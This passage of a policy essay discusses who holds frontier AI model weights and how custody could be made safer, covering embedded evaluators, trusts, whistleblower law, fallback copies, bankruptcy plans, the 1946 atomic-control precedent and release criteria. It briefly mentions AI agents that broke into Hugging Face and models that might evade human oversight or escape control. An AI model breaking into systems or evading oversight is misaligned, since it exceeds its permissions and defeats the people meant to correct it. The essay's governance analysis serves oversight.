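Forcing companies to publish their models could also backfire. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that charges a low fee at first so that a customer gains experience with its model and stays. If the law requires full openness, switching can become so easy that the developer charges more from the start instead. The customer may then do less with the model, even though it is more open.

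These incentives affect how fast companies build models as well as how they release them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe, so each considers only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative case, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research spending. If every company published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Publishing weights months after training, as Moonshot and Zhipu do, falls well short of immediately publishing findings, because a company can still profit from being first.

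## Ways to make custody less fragile

A company that profits from keeping a model private, or from publishing one first, is a poor judge of its own custody. Most proposals for improving custody therefore let outsiders inspect the company, influence its decisions or hold a copy of the model, though each of these can introduce a new weakness.

| Arrangement | What it mainly reduces | What it may worsen | Has anyone tried it? |
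|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Leaks, and capture if they may look for it | Leaks, through the evaluators' own systems | Yes, since early 2026 |
| Trusts and foundations | Capture by investors or managers | Lock-out, if a board fight stops the company | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection | Leaks and capture | Capture by a government that applies the rules selectively | Partly, in a few US states |
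| Fallback copies for essential users | Lock-out | Leaks | Yes, at the Pentagon |
| Plans for bankruptcy or sale | Lock-out, and capture by a buyer | Leaks, if the plan adds a backup copy | Yes, for banks |
| International custody | Capture by one country | Lock-out of countries outside it | No, and the nuclear version failed in 1946 |
| Release by stated criteria | Lock-out | Misuse, if the criteria are wrong | Partly |

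### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues that testing this late could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its own use of a model, which nobody can judge from the finished product.

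In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models, in a pilot that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can, however, make them remove some sensitive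 details.

The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report. Better access lets evaluators learn more, but readers can check a smaller share of what the evaluators learned.

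OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

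Transluce's staff get six weeks at OpenAI, which must approve each of them and decides on any request for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He is glad that the programme exists but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

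None of this does much about capture yet. To detect capture, an evaluator would need to know who in the company can use an unreleased model without leaving a record, and how far ahead that model is of everyone else's. OpenAI's four assessors are studying how models behave, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because a company whose AI greatly speeds up its research could get far ahead of its rivals.

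Evaluators with access also need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would like more of the evidence to be public. Anthropic's redactions show that this will be hard while the same evidence is commercially valuable.

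Evaluators are also a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key in March that let them run public models at METR's expense. Other attacks in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the AI company's premises and equipment, but the company can then more easily watch what they are looking at.

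### Boards, trusts and legal duties

Evaluators can report a problem, but somebody else has to act on it. At OpenAI, Transluce can take complaints to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the non-profit foundation keep control of safety decisions.

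Whether it uses this power is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the reorganisation, sees early signs that the non-profit is not overseeing safety as closely as the agreements intended. It wants the non-profit to answer for its handling of a recent safety incident, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the models involved after only partial repairs. The coalition is hardly neutral, but its question is fair, because outsiders can't tell whether a committee that never overrules management is neglecting its job or has had no reason to intervene.

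The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors, have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust hasn't been through a public fight with management, so nobody knows whether the directors it elects could dismiss a popular chief executive and keep the staff. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but couldn't do so and keep the staff. Trustees would be in a stronger position if they had their own staff, direct contact with the evaluators and an agreed plan for running the company during a dispute.

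Ordinary internal controls may protect against capture better than the right to appoint directors. Any unusual use of an unreleased model could require approval from two people in different departments and be recorded in logs that no single executive can delete. A chief executive could still order both people to approve, but at least two more people would know about the use.

Those people also need somewhere to report their concerns. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. It doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper. Other California laws protect workers who report crimes. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third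 parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. A company needs a rule like this to protect its secrets, but an engineer who thinks that both the company's leaders and the government are involved in a capture has few safe options.

The California law also makes companies report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. A company that discovers a theft could therefore wait to report it until someone has been harmed, although other users would benefit most from an earlier warning. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights confidentially.

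Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement is better than relying on companies to invite evaluators, because a company can stop inviting them. But the auditors will need rules to check, and existing rules mostly address dangerous models rather than misuse by the managers who control them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might evade human oversight. It doesn't clearly cover a senior employee who deliberately misuses an obedient internal model.

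### Copies for people who cannot wait

A hospital that depends on a hosted model can guard against losing access by keeping a model on its own machines. Similarly, the Pentagon already has copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off or alter. Anthropic or its competitors could offer such copies to vetted hospitals, power companies and incident responders.

Giving 100 hospitals a copy of a frontier model would be reckless, because most of them guard their computers much less well than the Pentagon does. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted in memory, so that a hospital's technicians can use the model without reading them. But in 2025 academic researchers defeated this kind of protection with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and a thief who had bribed a technician could do the same.

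For most of these users, an open model is a better fallback. It adds no new risk of a leak, and Hugging Face's investigators showed that a model well behind the frontier can be good enough. A hospital would still have to pay for the hardware, though several could share one installation to reduce the cost. It would also have to test the fallback every few months, since instructions and software written for one model may not work with another. Only the few organisations that face attackers with the newest tools and can guard the weights properly, such as the operator of a national grid, would then need vetted copies of closed models.

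A US national-security memorandum from June 2026 seeks to stop suppliers from disabling or altering AI systems that the government uses. This is reasonable for a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose doctors shouldn't lose a tool because of a contract dispute. It is more worrying if an agency began using a model against the president's opponents, because the supplier would lose one of its few ways to stop the abuse. A rule could guarantee service for listed essential uses and let a court, rather than the supplier or the agency, decide about other uses.

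### If a holder fails, splits or is sold

A failing AI company's weights may be its most valuable asset, and its creditors will want to sell them to the highest bidder. Similarly, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, the DNA records of about 15 million customers became assets the court could sell. More than two dozen American states sued to stop a sale without the customers' consent. A non-profit led by the company's founder eventually bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep the old privacy policy, but a less scrupulous buyer might have offered more.

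California requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not what will happen to those weights if the company goes bankrupt. A useful plan would specify who guards the weights from the day of the bankruptcy filing, how long customers keep their service, and what security a buyer must have before receiving them. It would also set aside enough money to run the service for a few months. If a company splits, both halves will want a copy, which would double the number of holders. The plan should specify which half keeps the weights and who checks that the other has deleted its copies.

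Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to write plans for their own failure. Such plans help only if regulators test them. Silicon Valley Bank filed one in December 2022, three months before it collapsed, and its failure was still chaotic. A similar plan for an AI company would need some legal force, because a bankruptcy court may otherwise put creditors first. It would also have to cover staff, since a buyer who gets the weights but loses the engineers may be unable to run the model safely.

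An encrypted backup, with the key split among three trustees, would preserve the model if the company's own copy disappeared. The trustees would also need instructions for what to do if nobody suitable wants the model, which might be to destroy it.

### Lessons from 1946 for joint control

All these arrangements leave the model within reach of one government. To protect against capture by that government, several countries would have to share control.

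The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, rejected a system in which countries ran their own nuclear plants and inspectors looked for cheating, on the grounds that rivals would sooner or later outwit the inspectors. Instead, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would spread these plants around the world, so that if a country seized the ones on its territory, the others would have warning and some time to respond.

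Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added that countries should be punished for violations and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first, with controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer would have worked. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and neither side trusted the other enough to go first.

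Joint control of AI would face the same difficulty over who goes first, and verification would be harder. An authority could watch uranium mines, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a portable drive. The authority would have to control chips and data centres instead. Data centres are at least easier to detect, because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what a multinational project should look like if the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. That could happen if the project's AI improved so fast that nobody else could catch up, because whoever decided what the AI should obey would then have great power over everyone. The note favours a coalition of democratic governments, because the others could resist if one member turned authoritarian. It does not favour including every country, partly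 because the United States would probably not accept that. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the weights or attack the project.

The coalition would weight votes so that small countries did not have far more power per person than large ones. It would fix the votes in advance so that no country could gain more by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding date for renegotiation. Forethought cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%.

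Intelsat's members could safely renegotiate because a satellite network gave nobody the power to ignore the result. A coalition partner that physically held the most powerful AI might refuse to renegotiate. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and says only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable. A joint project would protect its members against any one of them seizing control, but it would do little for countries outside it and would lose the protection that rival projects provide. Leaks could also increase, because every member would want its own staff on site.

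### Opening models by stated criteria

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use for disinformation, in stages during 2019. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Others had built similar models in the meantime. OpenAI had not committed in advance to publishing the full model once that model had passed particular tests, so the delay depended on its own judgement throughout.

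Since then developers have written more detailed rules, but Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Tse and colleagues give developers a framework for considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. They deliberately leave out the risk that AI escapes human control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That choice may need revising, since nobody can switch off a published model that starts causing trouble on other people's machines.

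Release criteria can also depend on whether comparable models are already open. A company might promise to publish a model once an equally capable open model has been available for six months, unless evaluators find a danger that the open model doesn't share. By then publishing would add little risk, and the company could no longer keep an old model private just to protect its income. The rule's flaw is that one careless release by a competitor would start the six-month period for everyone. The exception for specific dangers is therefore essential, particularly for biology, where society may be little better prepared after six months.

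Someone other than the developer should decide whether a model meets the criteria. Embedded evaluators could do this with the access they already have, if their contracts let them publish their conclusion. Setting a fixed review date would also help, because a defender-first window works only if defenders know how long they have to prepare.

### What could happen soon

People who disagree about release can still agree on several of these measures, because every developer is a custodian for a while. Moonshot held the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days after it began selling access, and for longer before that while training and testing the model. An open developer can also suffer a theft or a captured training run in that time. Evaluators, confidential reporting of stolen weights and protection for whistleblowers would therefore help whether companies later publish their models, keep them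 or compete to sell them.

Fallbacks that use open models are also widely acceptable and need no new law. Supporters of custody lose nothing from them, as the models are already public, and supporters of release get more people running their own models. Bankruptcy plans matter most to those who want a few holders or several rivals, but people who favour release would also gain from a rule that stopped unpublished weights from being sold to the highest bidder. Release criteria are a harder compromise, because supporters of custody would have to accept that some models will be released on a known date, and supporters of release would have to accept that a few may never be.

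Better terms for evaluators are the one change that could come within months; international custody is years away at best. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not yet settled how much the assessors will see.
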